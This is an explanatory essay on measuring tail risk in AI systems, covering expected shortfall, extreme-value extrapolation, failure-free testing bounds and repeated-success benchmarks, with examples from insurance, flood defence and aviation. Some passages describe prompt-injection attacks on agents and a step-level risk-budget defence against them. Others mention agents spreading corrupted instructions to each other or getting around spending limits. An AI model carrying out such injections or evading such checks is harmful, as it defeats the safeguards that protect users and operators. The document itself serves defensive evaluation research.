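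This doesn't rule out estimating or testing expected shortfall. Elicitability is about ranking forecasts by their average score, and no score helps much when there are hardly any losses to compare the forecasts with. The synchronised fleet can easily go 100 days without a failure, and in that time a forecaster who predicts almost no risk will score better than one who predicts the risk correctly.

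### Choosing the level

Regulators use different measures. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover the 99.5% quantile of their losses over one year. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, used to base capital for trading losses on a 99% quantile but has switched to expected shortfall at 97.5%. For a normal distribution, the two banking measures are almost the same (2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean), so the switch mainly affects portfolios with heavier tails. Banks still use quantiles to check their models because they only need to count the days when losses exceeded the forecast.

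The insurers' rule would show the synchronised fleet's greater tail risk even though it uses a quantile, because it covers a year. If the days are independent, the 99.5% quantile of the annual loss is 9,000 for the synchronised fleet and about 3,800 for the scattered one. Expected shortfall at Basel's level would show the difference even over a single day, at 400 for the synchronised fleet and about 18 for the scattered one. The period and the level can therefore matter as much as the choice between a quantile and an average.

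AI has no comparable convention. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained language models whose users can choose how much weight to put on the worst outputs. They say they don't know how users should make that choice, and found no generally accepted procedure in other fields that use expected shortfall. People in those fields usually follow a regulation or try several levels and see how much the result changes.

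Expected shortfall can be redundant with the mean if its level q is badly chosen. If a population causes losses on less than a 1 − q share of days, the worst 1 − q share contains every loss plus some days with none, so expected shortfall is just the mean divided by 1 − q. For the synchronised fleet at 95%, this gives 10/0.05 = 200. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this result. In safety tests, failures are often rarer than 5%. Expected shortfall at 95% ranks any two systems with failures this rare in the same order as the mean does, and it looks more dramatic only because it is 20 times larger.

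Bourigault and colleagues estimated the average of the worst 10% of runs for workflows in which a language model answers a question and then reviews the answer several times. They compared concentrating test queries on the steps that most affect this tail average with concentrating them on those that most affect the mean. On financial questions, focusing on the tail gave clearly worse estimates in 15 of 16 settings and clearly better ones in none. On harder multiple-choice questions, with scoring that severely penalised confident mistakes, it gave clearly better estimates in 23 of 24 settings. Whether a tail measure needs its own testing strategy depends on how common failures are and how the scoring treats them.

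### Tail scores for language models

The most direct attempt to rank language models by expected shortfall is *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026). The researchers gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three language models, two of which were also among the 11, rate each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They scaled each type of harm from 0 to 1 and combined the four ratings h₁ to h₄ into one score:

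−log[(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)].

A response with no detected harm scores 0, and the score rises steeply as any one rating approaches 1. The main result for each model is its expected shortfall at 95%, which depends on about 45 prompts.

Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, and conclude that evaluators should look beyond averages. Their main table offers little support for this. The models rank in the same order by mean and by expected shortfall, except for one swap between neighbours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 and 0.463) but a higher expected shortfall (3.78 and 3.50). Their 95% intervals overlap on both measures, so even this swap could be noise. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest difference in expected shortfall is 13%. The models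 also differ more in their means, which span a factor of almost 14, than in their tails, which span a factor of 5.

The paper also describes a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Their tail scores differ by 0.45, with an interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the true difference might be zero.

The agreement between the rankings is unsurprising because the mean includes the tail. The mean equals 0.95 times the average of the better 95% of scores plus 0.05 times expected shortfall. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model on both measures, the worst 5% of prompts contribute about half of the mean. For Llama 3.1 405B, the riskiest, they contribute about a fifth. A model can have a low mean and a high expected shortfall only if its other responses are unusually good, and none of the 11 models has such a pattern compared with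 the others.

The scores are also judges' ratings, not losses, and the researchers say they treat them as meaningful only for ordering responses, not as calibrated harm. A quantile suits such ratings because stretching the scale doesn't change which response sits at the 95% level. Expected shortfall is an average, so it depends on how much worse a score of 8 is than a score of 4. The models' expected shortfalls range from 1.7 to 8.4 with the logarithm and from 0.77 to 0.998 without it. The order changes little, but we can't conclude from these figures that one model's worst responses do twice as much damage as another's.

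The tail scores are more useful for showing which problems contribute most to the worst responses. Unreliable claims have the highest average rating for all 11 models. But among the worst 5% of responses, bias is the largest contributor for eight models, including both Llamas, and unreliable claims are the largest for the other three. A developer trying to fix the worst responses would therefore often start with a different problem than one trying to lower the average.

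Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that an average-like score can hide differences in the tail. They compared versions of a very small model trained on different shares of its worst answers, using an automated judge that gave safer answers higher scores. Averaged over the worst 80% of answers, a version trained on the worst 10% scored 9.14 and one trained on the worst 90% scored 8.74. Averaged over the worst 20%, they scored 8.48 and 5.57, so the gap grew from 0.40 to 2.91, although the same judge had guided the training. The effect therefore exists in at least some models, but SHARP's 11 models show little of it.

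### A tail limit on an agent's steps

A tail measure can also be used to control an agent while it works. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent a fixed risk budget for a whole workflow. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs and gives each a risk score, using rules about the tool and its arguments together with a smaller language model's judgement. It then takes a weighted average of the highest scores. The scores of steps already taken count against the budget. If the average exceeds what remains, the system rejects the step and tries another action. After repeated failures, it stops the workflow.

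The weighted average is a spectral measure with weights proportional to e^u between u = 0.95 and u = 1. Since e^u grows by only about 5% over that range, the measure is nearly the same as ordinary expected shortfall. The paper's formula computes it from the highest 11 of the 200 sampled scores.

Averaged over four models, the system reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 77% with no defence to 45%. For indirect injection, where the malicious instructions arrive through material the agent reads, the rate fell from 49% to 30%. Replacing the tail measure with a plain average raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 from 48% to 78%. Some of that increase may simply reflect a looser limit, because an average is lower than a tail average and so lets more steps through for the same budget. A looser limit doesn't explain everything, though, since performance on harmless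 tasks fell slightly, from 95% to 92%.

These results are averages that ignore severity, so they can't show whether the system prevents the worst outcomes in particular. Pan and colleagues also plot the upper tail of the risk costs, which is much thinner with their system than without it. But the costs come from the same scorer that the system uses to reject steps, so the system will look good by this measure even if the scorer misses the most harmful actions. An independent estimate of the damage in each successful attack would be a better test.

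Both projects also measure tails over something much smaller than a population. SHARP covers the worst prompts for one model, with one response to each, and Pan and colleagues consider the worst possible outputs of one step. Neither test could detect a thousand agents all failing on the same day. Detecting that would require taking the worst 5% over runs of the whole population.

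## Extreme-value theory and losses beyond the data

A thousand population runs would be an unusually large test, yet the worst 5% would contain only 50 losses. An operator planning for years of deployment may care about losses that occur once in 10,000 runs, and a thousand-run test has a 90% chance of including none. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates such losses by extrapolating from the largest ones in the data. Engineers use it to design flood defences, and insurers use it to price cover for very large claims.

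### The largest loss in a sample

A simpler approach is to report the largest loss in the test, but this depends on how long the test was. If one run's loss is at most x with probability F(x), the largest loss in n independent runs is at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. For both tails in the first section, losses exceed $100,000 on 10% of days. With the exponential tail, losses exceed $300,000 on average once in 1,000 days and $500,000 once in 100,000 days. With the heavy tail, these figures are $1 million and $10 million. An evaluator who tests the same population for longer will therefore tend to report a larger maximum, and how much larger depends on the tail they are trying to measure.

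Worst-case scores on benchmarks have the same problem. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 1,188 items from public benchmarks, grouped under the four systemic risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Higher scores are safer. Each model received several altered versions of every item. Some changed the wording, register or framing, one asked the model to reconsider its answer, and one placed the request in a simulated deployment. The average score uses all of these versions, while the worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result.

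| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have the same average score, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 14 points. This suggests that Llama's bad answers are scattered over more items and that rewording a request often changes how it responds. But the drop from average to worst-case score also depends on the number of versions. A model that answers safely 85% of the time, independently for each version, would score 85 on average, 44 for the worst of five versions and 20 for the worst of ten. The 18 models can be fairly compared with each other because they all faced the same kinds of alteration, but their worst-case scores can't be fairly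 compared with those from another pipeline.

A minimum is also sensitive to errors in the altered items. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of these items still tested the original harm, so some of the lowest scores may come from items that tested something else. The final figure averages the minimums over more than a thousand items, so it doesn't estimate the most harmful thing a model might do.

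### Two limit theorems

Although the maximum keeps growing, its distribution often settles into a predictable shape. Block maxima, the older of the two classical methods, divides the observations into blocks of equal size, such as years, and keeps only the largest from each. It relies on a theorem that Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published in 1928. In *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, McNeil (1997) compares the theorem's importance to that of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many observations tend to follow a normal distribution.

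The theorem assumes that the losses are independent and share one distribution. Let Mₙ be the largest of n losses. Suppose that, after subtracting some number bₙ and dividing by some positive number aₙ, the distribution of Mₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit isn't concentrated on a single value. The limit must then be a generalised extreme value distribution:

P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)},

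where μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ, the tail index, the shape. (The formula applies where the square bracket is positive. At ξ = 0 it becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}.)

If ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding a large loss x falls roughly as x^(−1/ξ). Doubling x then divides that chance by about 32 at ξ = 0.2, by 4 at ξ = 0.5 and by only 2 at ξ = 1. The variance is infinite for ξ above 0.5, and the mean becomes infinite at ξ = 1. If ξ is negative, losses have a finite maximum. Jones and colleagues used the case ξ = 0 to forecast rare failures of language models. This case covers the normal and exponential distributions, but also the lognormal, which has a heavy tail.

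The second method uses every loss above a high threshold u. August Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands showed in the 1970s that, under the same condition, the amount by which these losses exceed u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(L − u > y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The tail index is the same as for block maxima, but σ now depends on the threshold u. The approximation becomes exact only as u approaches the largest possible loss, or infinity if there is no largest loss. This method usually wastes less data than block maxima. Dividing 1,000 runs into 20 blocks of 50 leaves only 20 maxima, and it discards the second-largest loss in a block even when it exceeds the maximum of every other block.

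Most textbook continuous distributions meet the condition, but the synchronised fleet from the earlier sections doesn't. Its daily loss is either 0 or 1,000, so the maximum over a long test is almost certainly 1,000, and rescaling it still gives a single value. If a population can only fail completely, there are no moderate losses to extrapolate from. The evaluator already knows the size of the worst daily loss and has to estimate how often it occurs.

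Engineers usually express their results as return levels. The 10,000-year return level is the level that a year's highest value has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding. The equivalent for population runs is the quantile of L at q = 0.9999. If each run lasts a day and the days are independent, a ten-year deployment has about a 31% chance of exceeding its 10,000-day return level.

### Extrapolating to a 1-in-10,000 loss

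Suppose that 50 of 1,000 population runs cause a loss above 10, and that the fitted scale σ is 5. Let p be the share of runs above the threshold, here 0.05. The chance that a run's loss exceeds some higher level x is p multiplied by the generalised Pareto probability. Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for x gives the quantile:

VaR_q = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/(1 − q))^ξ − 1].

Expected shortfall takes one more step. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain that losses above any higher threshold v also follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). When ξ is below 1, the average excess over v is that scale divided by 1 − ξ. Taking the quantile itself as the higher threshold gives

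ES_q = VaR_q + [σ + ξ(VaR_q − u)]/(1 − ξ).

| | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100 loss | 19 | 22 | 26 |
| 1-in-1,000 loss | 40 | 71 | 147 |
| 1-in-10,000 loss | 72 | 224 | 905 |
| Expected shortfall at q = 0.9999 | 93 | 447 | 4,512 |

The choice of ξ makes little difference to the 1-in-100 loss, because about ten of the runs exceeded it. It changes the 1-in-10,000 loss by a factor of almost 13 and the expected shortfall by a factor of 48. Expected shortfall is harder to estimate because it depends on the whole tail beyond the quantile.

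Fifty losses are too few to estimate ξ precisely. In large samples, the standard error of its maximum-likelihood estimate is (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. At ξ = 0.5 this is 1.5/√50, or about 0.21, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.92. Even if σ is exactly 5, the 1-in-10,000 loss ranges from about 50 to about 1,600 across that interval.

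Adding runs reduces the standard error slowly. Lowering it to 0.05 would take 900 losses above the threshold, or 18,000 runs. That many runs would include nearly two 1-in-10,000 losses on average, so estimating losses that rare would no longer require extrapolating far beyond the data.

Belzile and Davison consider tails with ξ of 0.5 or more rare in applications, and they found that maximum-likelihood estimates perform worse for such tails. But insurers do encounter them. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, describe marine liability claims with an estimated ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, which makes it doubtful that even the mean is finite. Harm from agents might resemble either kind of data, so it seems unwise to exclude a ξ of 0.8 without evidence.

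### Danish fires and Dutch floods

McNeil's worked example uses 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses of more than 1 million kroner from 1980 to 1990, the largest of which was 263 million. One question was how to price cover for the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner, a range that contained only six losses. McNeil fitted generalised Pareto distributions above several thresholds, then altered the data to see how much a single fire affected the results. The amounts below are in millions of kroner.

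| Data used | Losses above threshold | ξ (standard error) | 1-in-1,000 loss | 1-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 95 | 306 |
| Threshold of 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 147 | 770 |
| Threshold of 10, largest loss removed | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 77 | 201 |
| Threshold of 10, a loss of 350 added | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 118 | 469 |

Removing one fire from a dataset of more than two thousand lowers the estimated 1-in-10,000 loss by a third. Evaluators should therefore think hard before discarding a disastrous run as an outlier or a sandbox glitch. They should also check such runs carefully, since a single recording error could distort the estimate just as much.

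The choice of threshold matters even more. If it's too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it's too high, few losses remain. The theorem requires a high enough threshold but doesn't specify how high. The indicated price for the 50-to-200 layer was 0.24 with a threshold of 4 and 0.13 with a threshold of 10. McNeil suggests that a cautious insurer might prefer the threshold of 4, although the model fits less well there, but adds that competition may favour the threshold of 10 because it makes the cover look cheaper. A developer estimating the tail risk of its own agents would be similarly tempted to choose a threshold that makes the risk look lower, so it would be sensible to fix the rule for choosing the threshold before the test begins.

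Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 rules for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory, partly because most distributions change gradually from ordinary to extreme values, so there is no correct threshold to find. They tried most of the rules on 139 summers of rainfall in Padova, Italy. The rules that fit a generalised Pareto distribution gave estimates of 108 to 125 millimetres for the 100-year return level of daily rainfall. Rules designed for simpler estimators, most of which assume that ξ is positive, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest estimate can't be right, because daily rainfall exceeded 48 millimetres on about 45 days in the record.

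A published interval may not include the uncertainty from choosing a threshold, since analysts often treat the threshold as fixed once they have chosen it. Estimates of high quantiles also tend to have skewed errors, so a symmetric "plus or minus" is misleading. Reporting the full interval at several thresholds is more informative, even if the intervals are very wide.

The Netherlands has had to build sea defences on the basis of such intervals. Its standards require coastal flooding to be rarer than once in 5,000 to once in a million years, depending on the place, but its water-level records cover at most about 140 years. *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data* (de Valk and van den Brink, 2025) discusses a 1993 study that was for many years the standard for designing and testing the defences. The study's 95% interval for the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland ran from 3.1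 to 6.9 metres above the national reference level. The sea had reached 3.85 metres there in the flood of 1953, so the interval included levels that the sea had already exceeded.

Waiting for more data does little to help. *Assessment of the still-water-level 1/10,000 years return values* (Roscoe, 2009) extended the records for five offshore stations from 1985 to 2007 and found no statistically significant change in the 10,000-year estimates.

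De Valk and van den Brink took the shape of the tail from more than 8,000 years of simulated weather and used measurements only for its location and scale. This reduced the uncertainty in the 10-million-year water level by a factor of 2.4 on average, after a rough allowance for errors in the simulations. They had good reasons to trust the simulated shape, because weather models that differed in resolution and in their treatment of the air near the sea surface produced similar tails, and the physics of large storms is well understood. Evaluators could try the same approach with low-compute simulations of agent populations, but they would first need comparable evidence that the simulated tail has the right shape.

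### When extrapolation fails

The theorems above assume independent observations, but successive days of one long deployment may not be independent, because agents might carry memories from one day to the next or a fault might persist until someone repairs it. If the 50 large losses in the earlier example came in ten clusters of five, they would provide roughly as much information about ξ as ten independent losses, and the standard error would be closer to 0.47 than 0.21. In simulations, Belzile and Davison found that ignoring this kind of dependence badly biases return levels.

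The usual remedy is declustering, which keeps only the worst loss in each cluster. Analysts also estimate the extremal index, which is 1 divided by the average cluster size (0.2 in this example), to convert the frequency of bad days into the frequency of bad episodes. But declustering leaves out the damage done on an episode's other days. When episodes last several days, it may be better to define L over a period long enough to contain a whole episode.

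A model update, a new tool or a tenfold increase in the number of agents can change the distribution of losses. Statisticians often account for such changes by letting the threshold or the scale depend on covariates, which are measured conditions such as the number of agents. These models need a lot of data, so analysts tend to set the threshold fairly low, at around the 80% or 90% quantile. The models work best when the test covers a range of conditions. Analysts can use runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to estimate how losses grow with population size, but not to determine the effect of a model version that nobody has run.

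A generalised Pareto distribution with positive ξ has no maximum, but real losses do. Albrecher and Beirlant describe two remedies. Truncation cuts the tail off at a maximum, while tempering makes the probability of larger losses fall faster beyond a certain size, as might happen if an insurer inspects its largest claims more strictly. For example, they estimate that annual flood losses in Germany can't exceed 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. That estimate is based on 34 annual totals, which seems like too little data to establish a maximum with confidence.

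A ceiling known in advance is much more useful. Suppose the agents in the worked example can spend at most 300 per run, and that spending is the only harm they can do. Any loss that would have been larger then stops at 300. The expected shortfall at q = 0.9999 becomes 93, 281 or 300 for the three values of ξ, instead of 93, 447 or 4,512. A spending limit can therefore reduce the uncertainty more than thousands of extra runs would, provided that the agents can't get around it. (Power laws fitted to cascades among agents have a natural ceiling too, because a cascade can't involve more agents than there are.)

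Sometimes the ceiling applies only to what the evaluator can observe. If testers halt every run once its damage reaches 40, they know only that a halted run would have lost at least 40. Insurers have the same problem with claims that are still open, and call such data censored. Albrecher and Beirlant describe one correction, which divides a standard estimate of ξ by the proportion of the largest observations that are complete. This is reasonable if testers stop every run at the same loss, but not if they step in early whenever a run looks likely to end badly.

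The most serious problem for tests of AI agents is that a mechanism that causes large losses may be absent from the data. Suppose ordinary failures follow the distribution in the worked example with ξ = 0.2, but in one run out of 5,000 the agents also spread a corrupted instruction to each other and cause a loss of 10,000. There is an 82% chance that 1,000 runs include no such event. In that case, even an evaluator who estimated the ordinary tail perfectly would put the 1-in-10,000 loss at 72, when it is about 10,000. A confidence interval for ξ wouldn't reveal the error, because it describes only the uncertainty about the failures that the test sampled.

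Natural hazards can change in this way too. De Valk and van den Brink warn that a warmer climate may bring new kinds of storm, such as the remnants of tropical cyclones, and that the tail for each kind would need to be estimated separately. The physics can also change as events get larger. Waves in shallow water, for example, stop growing once they start to break, so smaller waves are a poor guide to the largest.

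Practitioners respond by adding information from outside the data. McNeil suggests stress scenarios, in which analysts add hypothetical losses to the record and see how the estimates change. Insurers also use catastrophe models, which simulate the event that causes the damage. Both methods can include mechanisms that have never appeared in a test, but analysts must first think of the mechanism and then judge its probability, which no limit theorem can supply.

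## How much failure-free testing proves

Extreme-value methods need some large losses to extrapolate from, but many safety tests end without a single failure. The evaluator then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

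(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Establishing a bound of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

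A system can pass a test without a failure and still cause a lot of harm in use. Finding no failures in 1,000 answers puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a system giving a million answers a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

The test is also hard to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. To be 95% sure of passing, a developer needs a system that fails about once in 585,000 trials, which is nearly 60 times better than the rate being claimed. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would then require about 47,000 trials.

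### The limits of testing alone

Aviation rules require critical aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so one copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more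 than ten copies.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing bugs reduced a program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. They extrapolated the trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

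Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior distribution (the assessor's beliefs before the test) and updates it with the results. They modelled an assessor with no useful prior knowledge by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor's probability of getting through another t hours is

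t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance that a failure-free run will double in length is therefore always one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An assessor who gives even odds of a million more hours after so short a test must have been almost that confident before it. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor starts at 46%.

### Prior evidence, design and faster tests

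Assessors do know something before testing, but it is difficult to turn that knowledge into a full prior distribution, which requires a probability for every possible range of p. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs the assessor can defend. It then finds the least favourable conclusion among all the priors consistent with those beliefs.

In the basic version that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe, the assessor needs p to be at most b. Before testing, they have confidence θ that it meets a stricter engineering goal, ε. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, because an unacceptable system there is the hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that p is at most b is then

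θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the requirement is 1 in 10,000 and the goal is 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in the requirement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the test, but an assessor with even odds needs slightly more trials than the rule of three requires. If an assessor is confident only that the system meets the requirement, and not any stricter goal, failure-free trials never raise their worst-case confidence, because all the probability could lie right at the edge of the requirement, where testing can't separate good systems from bad ones.

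*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) applies the same approach to future operation. With 90% confidence in the goal above, 30,000 clean trials imply at least a 72% chance that the next 30,000 are clean, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed assessor. Salako and Muhammad also warn that the worst prior depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another.

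Arguments from design can also provide confidence, although Littlewood and Strigini didn't think they could support very low failure rates. If a development method has produced ten products that all met their requirements, an assessor who started with no view should give the next one an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting its own. Mathematical proofs can be stronger, but they apply to a formal description of a program and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

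System architecture may be more useful for agents. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how it can reduce the assessment to simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent proposes a prohibited payment once in 1,000 tasks, and a much simpler program is meant to block all of them. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the blocking program contains any fault, the chance of a prohibited payment getting through is at most about 1 in 100,000. The assessor doesn't need to estimate how often the two fail together, because a program without faults never fails. (Their doubts about the agent and the blocker do have to be independent.)

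Accelerated testing runs more demands in less time. Butler and Finelli found that it works only for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.32 years for one that receives one input a day. An agent that handles a few requests a day is closer to the second case, and running thousands of copies of it costs much less than running thousands of flight computers.

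In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests could show. As tests get longer, doubts about the test equipment and the method for recognising failures matter more. If an automated judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound from a clean test doubles to 6/n, and if it always misses one type of failure, the test gives no bound on that type.

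### Miles driven by autonomous vehicles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to driverless cars in 2016. The American traffic death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

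Companies have since built much larger fleets. Waymo said in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. But those miles were spread across many software versions and came largely from carrying the public, so we can't use them to establish whether a new version is safe enough to release.

Researchers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from fewer miles. Salako and Zhao describe using conservative Bayesian inference to identify when road testing can't succeed, and to make use of evidence from an older system when there is reason to believe the new one is no worse. Another approach is to count an event that is more common than deaths. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analyse 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, during tests by four companies in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The companies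 drove about 4.3 million miles in total, less than 2% of Kalra and Paddock's distance. That is enough to study disengagements but not deaths. However, a dangerous manoeuvre doesn't count as a disengagement if nobody takes over.

### The profile tested and the independence of trials

The rule of three bounds a system's failure rate only for the mix of demands (the operational profile) used in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test with nine cats for every dog, 86% with the proportions reversed, and 90.7% with Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs.

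The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 tasks without a failure, but only 30 of them involve payments. The bound for all tasks in that mix is 1 in 10,000, but the bound for payments is about 10%. If a customer uses the agent for payments 20% of the time, its overall failure rate could be about 2%, or 200 times the original bound. An attacker who looks for the demands most likely to cause a failure changes the profile even more. Testers can also deliberately concentrate on dangerous demands and reweight the results (importance sampling), but they still need to know how common those demands are in use.

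Trials also have to be independent. The synchronised fleet of a thousand agents has a 74% chance of going 30 days without a failure. An evaluator who treated those 30,000 agent-days as independent trials would put the failure rate at no more than 1 in 10,000, when it is actually 1 in 100. The 30 days provide only 30 independent trials, which support an upper bound of about 10%.

Failures that cluster over time cause the same problem in tests of a single agent. Salako and Zhao use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous execution failed. If 1% of executions fail, in bursts that last 100 executions on average, the agent has a 36% chance of completing 10,000 executions without a failure. If failures were independent, it would practically never do so.

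Salako and Zhao found that, as a result, a clean test can sometimes justify less confidence than a test with a few failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against long bursts. They also found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, more clean trials eventually reduce it. This seems to happen because a system whose failures come in extremely long bursts is about as likely to pass a long test as a short one, while a good system with occasional isolated failures is less likely to pass a longer test. A long clean record can therefore make it more likely that the system is the bad kind.

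### Repeated success on the same task

Agent benchmarks increasingly report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task k times in a row. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) takes the measure from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. If every run of a task is independent and succeeds with probability s, pass^k for that task is sᵏ. A benchmark then averages pass^k over its tasks, which is not the same as raising the average success rate to the power k.

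Suppose agent M always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent N succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Both have an average success rate of 90%. But pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, is 90% for M and only 43% for N. On eight different tasks chosen at random, either agent has a 43% chance of succeeding at all of them.

So pass^k is useful to someone who will run the same task repeatedly. M's failures are also easier to manage, since a developer can find the tasks M can't do and avoid giving it those. But pass^k doesn't estimate the chance of success on k separate demands, and repeating tasks adds much less evidence about rare failures than testing new tasks. For example, an agent might pass 1,000 tasks 30 times each. If it always fails on 0.2% of possible tasks, there is a 14% chance that the 1,000 include none of those, and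 no number of repeats will reveal the problem. The 30,000 runs therefore count as only 1,000 trials for failures of this kind.

Current benchmarks are far smaller than that. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each. A perfect score would bound the failure rate at 11% if each task is treated as one trial. Counting all 130 runs as separate trials would give an apparent bound of 2.3%. In Gupta's experiments, one type of agent succeeded on all five scheduling tasks when no faults were injected, but its failure rate on new scheduling tasks could still be as high as 45%. These benchmarks can compare agents that fail often, but they are too small to show that failures are rare.

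### Reliability engineering for agents

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents, because three things it requires are "presently ill-defined". An agent might reach the right answer through an unsafe action, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. It might encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. Its operating conditions also change as software, data and users change.

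They propose measuring behaviour that researchers can already observe. Besides the frequency and severity of violations, which make up the safety score described earlier, their twelve metrics cover:

- consistency, from the outcomes, sequences of actions and costs of repeated runs
- robustness to reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats
- predictability, from how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success

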